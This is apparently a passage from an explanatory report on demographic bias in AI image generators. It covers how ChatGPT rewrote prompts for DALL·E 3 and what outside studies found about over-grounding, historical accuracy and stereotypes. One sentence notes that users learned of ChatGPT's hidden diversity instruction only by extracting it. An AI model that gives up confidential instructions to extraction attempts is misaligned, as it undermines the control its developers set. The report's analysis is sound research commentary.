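In its 2025 comparison, OpenAI acknowledged that 4o image generation still favoured men, and said it would use heterogeneous output frequency and entropy as its main measures of progress. It planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training. In the long run, it wanted the people drawn for underspecified prompts to reflect the user's location, which would make a single worldwide percentage a poor measure of success.

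OpenAI's later system cards do not follow up on those metrics. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, contain no demographic measurements. Both deal mainly with how well the safeguards block prohibited images, such as sexual or violent ones. A newer card covers Images 2.6, and its summary on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but not demographics. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

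Researchers can no longer generate new DALL·E 3 images through the API. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 were due to be retired on the same day in May 2026, so researchers can't use the API to compare new images from the two models either. They can still relabel saved images, including those that Raza and colleagues released, and study any revised prompts that developers kept. But they can't generate a larger sample of chief executives or repeat a request with the rewriting suppressed.

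## Where rewriting goes wrong, and what can be said for it

In its 2023 system card, OpenAI warned that rewriting a prompt could change its meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what the user wanted. It gave a few example images of changed meaning but no figures for how often this happened. Most of the figures come from outside researchers, some of whom tested other image models.

### Changed meaning

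OpenAI used the term "over-grounding" for adding attributes that a request did not need. In its oddest example, one prompt describes tiny potato kings on thrones, and another on the same theme includes two humans among the potato citizens: a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and a young white woman with freckles. ChatGPT's instructions from October 2023 allowed it to change only descriptions of humans, and OpenAI may have added that line because of cases like this one. Read literally, though, the line would prevent ChatGPT from giving a potato an ethnicity but would still allow it to add people to the scene.

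An added word can also change more than the person it describes. OpenAI shows a picture of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, then another made from the same prompt with "Japanese" added. The man's ethnicity changed, and so did the blurred park behind him. This is only one pair of pictures, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same seed for both. With different seeds, the park would probably have changed anyway.

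The violinist example is better evidence, because OpenAI printed a row of pictures for each version of the prompt. The violinist looked Asian when the prompt described the guitarist beside her as Asian. Researchers have since found similar effects within a single person, so a rewriter that makes one trait more varied can make another less so. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* reports that adding one trait to a job title, as in "An Asian botanist", increased the skew in the traits the prompt left unspecified across newer image models. "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. In a run of 50 DALL·E 3 images for *DebiasPI*, balancing the races left almost everyone with medium brown skin.

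Sometimes ChatGPT failed to add diversity at all. OpenAI asked it for four images of two people who worked at "The Bank of the People" and held signs reading "we the people". OpenAI uses the pictures from before its changes to show that DALL·E 3 could draw very similar people each time. It also notes that a prompt like this can bypass the diversity rule through the context of the chat, but doesn't explain how or say how often this happens.

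Rewriting detailed prompts causes a different problem, because the user has already made most of the choices. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had four language models rewrite prompts for three other image generators. Five of the prompts were long ones from an image-sharing website. When a prompt described a soldier with a gun, the language models flagged the gun as objectionable, and one of them, Mistral, turned all four soldiers into women. Rewrites of short prompts rarely had these problems.

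The best reply is that a rewriter should leave such prompts alone. OpenAI says its system rewrote only prompts that needed grounding, and Peinl suggests explicitly instructing the rewriter to do the same. But the potato kings show that the rewriter also has to detect when a prompt has no people in it. OpenAI says over-grounding was a problem especially in early versions, which implies it became less common, but the company published no figures.

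### False history

Some prompts don't mention race because they refer to historical people whose race is already known. If a rewriter diversifies "the founding fathers", for example, it makes the picture false. Google ran into this problem in February 2024, when its Gemini model drew Black German soldiers in the Second World War, a case Peinl cites. Google then paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Gemini was a different company's system, so the episode isn't evidence about DALL·E 3.

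Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested DALL·E 3 in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a type of participant, and used 600 to study race and 156 to study gender. For each entry, they asked for the faces of representative people, ran Kärkkäinen and Joo's classifier on the picture and compared the result with the makeup of the real group. They then repeated the requests, adding one of two diversity instructions from earlier research. One asked for people from diverse racial groups, and the other said that anyone could have the role, whatever their skin colour or race.

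One of their scores is the share of the classifier's seven race groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Without a diversity instruction, DALL·E 3 averaged 64.9%, or about four and a half groups out of seven. Adding either instruction lowered this to about four. The researchers then tried three fixes, each of which used a language model to work on the prompt first.

| Help given along with the diversity instruction | "Diverse groups" wording | "Anyone can have the role" wording |
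|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Reasoning step by step | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

Adding retrieved facts to the prompts more than made up for the loss. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to build their answer key from Wikipedia passages, and they found the facts for the prompts with the same search method, so some of the gain may come from that overlap. Two people checked 100 of the race entries and judged about 92.5% of the labels correct.

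The drop of about eight points is more informative than the scores. The classifier often misreads Latino and Southeast Asian faces, so it can label a crowd of one race as several. The score also penalises adding extra groups more than replacing the correct group with a wrong one. If the real group was entirely white and the picture showed only East Asian people, the picture would score 71% for being right about five of the seven groups, which is better than DALL·E 3's average.

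Even without a diversity instruction, the pictures showed about 1.3 more races than were in the real groups they depicted. Wan and colleagues used the API's default settings, so OpenAI's own rewriting was presumably active and may have added some of the extra races. The gender results are harder to use because one set of four scores for DALL·E 3 is identical to a set for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

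These diversity instructions were also blunter than OpenAI's rule, which required realistic choices. Peinl's rewriters had more freedom to judge when diversity made sense, and they handled most of the historical prompts correctly. There were exceptions: Mistral made three of four kings of England women, and ChatGPT asked for a female pope. (Stable Diffusion 3.5 ignored that and drew a Black pope.)

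OpenAI reported a much higher score for DALL·E 3 in March 2025. On its own test of "ahistorical and unrealistic bias", the people DALL·E 3 drew matched the expected traits 92% of the time, compared with 97% for 4o image generation. The 92% isn't comparable with Wan's 64.9% because the prompts were different. OpenAI used only prompts with a single expected answer, including some that weren't historical, such as "A stereotypical Indian person". Wan's groups were often more obscure, and some were racially mixed. ChatGPT's known instructions had also lacked the diversity rule for about a year by then, so the 92% probably doesn't show how DALL·E 3 did under that rule.

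### The rewriter's own stereotypes

A rewriter can introduce a stereotype while adding ordinary detail. Alsudais asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, and the revised prompt added "traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and a traditional dish. Across all nationalities, "traditional" appeared in 88.5% of the revised prompts about cooking, 31.5% of those about drinking coffee, 10.1% for jogging, 4.3% for soccer and 1% for working on a laptop.

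These differences matter for Alsudais's comparison of images with and without traditional dress (50.3% against 16.6%), because it pools all five activities. Cooking had the most prompts containing "traditional" and the most traditional clothing, so the word and the clothing would be correlated even if the word had no effect on what people wore.

By a rough calculation, the mix of activities could explain about half of the gap. Alsudais reports how often traditional dress appeared in each activity, with DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro combined. If those rates held for DALL·E 3 alone and the word had no effect within any activity, the split would still be about 39% to 22%.

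The other half may reflect the rewriter's influence or the image model's own associations. The word "traditional" also often described food or kitchens. Gemini 3 Pro put people in traditional dress in 25.7% of its images, not far below DALL·E 3's 31.1%, so OpenAI's rewriter was not the only possible source. Alsudais could not see whether Google rewrote its prompts too. A direct test would have been to regenerate the images with "traditional" removed from the revised prompts and OpenAI's rewriting suppressed.

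Well-meant wording in a prompt can have bad results. One soccer prompt described players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", but Alsudais labelled the clothes in the resulting image both traditional and impractical.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* gives experimental evidence that standing instructions can increase bias, though not in DALL·E 3. It covers two newer systems, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, in which a language model reads the user's prompt under a system prompt and passes its internal representation of the text to the image generator. The bias score runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is an even split between groups. These are the results for plain job titles:

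| Treatment | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| User's prompt rewritten | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| New instruction for each request (FairPro) | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt helped a little, and adding a fixed fairness instruction made things worse. FairPro, which did best, has the language model consider which stereotypes a particular request might trigger, then write a new system prompt that keeps the traits the user specified and varies the others. This took 5% more computing time on Qwen-Image and 23% more on SANA1.5. Even with FairPro, the scores stayed much closer to 1 than to 0.

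OpenAI's diversity rule was also a fixed instruction, but unlike the one in this test, it made ChatGPT name a descent and gender for each person. One rewritten prompt in the test turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which names no trait that an image model could draw. The poor results may be due more to vague wording than to rewriting in general.

### Who should choose the mix

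Another complaint is that users neither saw the diversity rule nor chose it. OpenAI's system card did disclose that it had deliberately chosen to show more diverse groups when a prompt didn't specify who was in them. Users could also click on an image to read the prompt behind it, where they might find that ChatGPT had added "South Asian", but not the odds it had been told to use. They learned about the instruction, including the change to equal odds, only because some of them extracted it.

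The odds matter because people disagree about the right mix. In Conitzer and Leben's example of American doctors, the share of Black doctors in the pictures would more than double if the pictures matched the country instead of the profession, and an even split among groups would raise it further. Matching the profession is accurate but repeats its inequalities. Matching the country shows what medicine might look like if race didn't affect who became a doctor, while an even split makes small groups more visible than they are in the population.

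Researchers also disagree about what mix of people the pictures should show. Peinl criticizes earlier studies for assuming an even split without defending it, and *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, which uses an even split itself, calls the proper standard an open question. Small batches make it harder to match real statistics. Fewer than 3% of Germany's professional firefighters are women, so a set of four pictures overstates their share if it includes one woman and repeats the stereotype if it includes none.

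Few people would want images to match the statistics every time. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) uses an even split of skin tones for "a person suspected of a crime" instead of arrest records, because those records partly reflect how the police operate.

OpenAI anticipated this problem in 2023, when it said that its choices might not match the makeup of "every, or even any," culture or region, and that it hoped to help users customise ChatGPT. In 2025, it added that its data didn't imply a single correct balance and that users could specify the traits they wanted. This is a fair answer for someone who wants one picture of a particular person, but it doesn't help someone who never thinks about the default, and it works less well for a set of pictures.

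*DebiasPI* shows how hard it was to get a particular mix from DALL·E 3. The researchers asked for 200 pictures to go with headlines about career success, and all but three showed men. When they listed "male" and "female" as options, 71% showed men, and when they asked for half and half, 56% did. DALL·E 3 could make only five of these pictures at a time, which may have made the balance harder to keep.

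The researchers dealt with this by having the program record the person's traits after each picture and stop offering any option that had reached its quota. This produced an almost perfectly even split of nine races in 50 pictures, and exactly 45 women and 5 men when they asked for 90% women. But a run meant to be 90% white came out 80% white. Counting also couldn't make DALL·E 3 draw something it wouldn't otherwise draw. Even when asked for mostly light skin, it never produced the four palest shades on a ten-shade scale.

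Nizam and Davis propose letting the user choose the target openly. The options include an even split, the makeup of the United States or the world, and a mix of the user's own. GPT-4o looks up the relevant figures, and the program records its sources and its confidence in them. If no good figures exist, it falls back on an even split of skin tones unless the user has set another. For a batch of *N* pictures in which group *i* should have a share *qᵢ*, the program makes about *qᵢN* pictures from a prompt that names that group. It then measures the share *pᵢ* that actually appears and calculates the error:

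$$E = \sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2.$$

With three skin-tone groups and an even target, the error is 0 if the pictures match the target and 0.67 if everyone falls into one group. The method cut the average error from 0.129 to 0.030 on a version of Stable Diffusion and from 0.029 to 0.007 on DALL·E 2. Nizam and Davis did not test DALL·E 3.

Two earlier methods made the Stable Diffusion results worse, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335, because they produced far too many people with dark skin. Nizam and Davis attribute this to the training captions, which mention dark skin more often than light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect and asking for light skin has little. If DALL·E 3 responded the same way, giving each group equal odds in ChatGPT's prompts would not have guaranteed an even mix in the pictures.

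The method is less well tested for the targets people argue about most. Figures for professions and countries usually use racial categories, but Nizam and Davis measured only skin tone, so they could not check whether the pictures matched. GPT-4o can also get the figures wrong, and someone has to choose the default for users who don't pick a target.

### The case for rewriting

The main advantage of rewriting is that a developer can do it without retraining the image model. OpenAI revised its diversity rule about a month after releasing DALL·E 3 by editing ChatGPT's instructions. Users and researchers can also inspect the rewritten prompt, as Alsudais did. OpenAI had changed DALL·E 2's defaults by reweighting its training images, but no user could see how that affected a particular request.

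Peinl provides some of the best evidence that rewriting can work. The study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate four images per prompt for 14 occupations with a known gender skew.

| Rewriter | Prompts that left out one gender | Men, all pictures | People who did not look white |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 61.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 0 | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 2 | 50.9% | 56.1% |
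| Llama | 7 | 54.1% | 47.5% |

If every picture had an even chance of showing a man or a woman, one or two of the 14 prompts would produce only men or only women by luck. Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral came close to that number. Llama helped much less, although its overall share of men was almost the same as ChatGPT's.

The difference seems to come from how the models wrote prompts. Claude and ChatGPT more often described specific, visible traits, while Llama and sometimes Mistral identified the likely biases but failed to turn that analysis into useful prompts. This would make sense of OpenAI's ban on the words "various" and "diverse" in ChatGPT's captions, since neither word describes a specific, visible trait.

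Rewriting works only when the language model predicts the bias and the image model follows the prompt. None of the four rewriters predicted that "an emotional person" would produce mostly women, so they varied age and ethnicity but largely did not vary gender. When prompts from two of them specified a ballet dancer with a prosthetic leg, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the prosthesis but left out the other leg.

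Rewriting also takes time. On Peinl's university hardware, the language model took about 20 seconds to write four prompts, longer than the 14 seconds the image generator took to draw the images. A smaller model, Phi-4, wrote the prompts in 0.4 seconds, but its prompts repeatedly included "diverse representation", which a picture of one person can't show.
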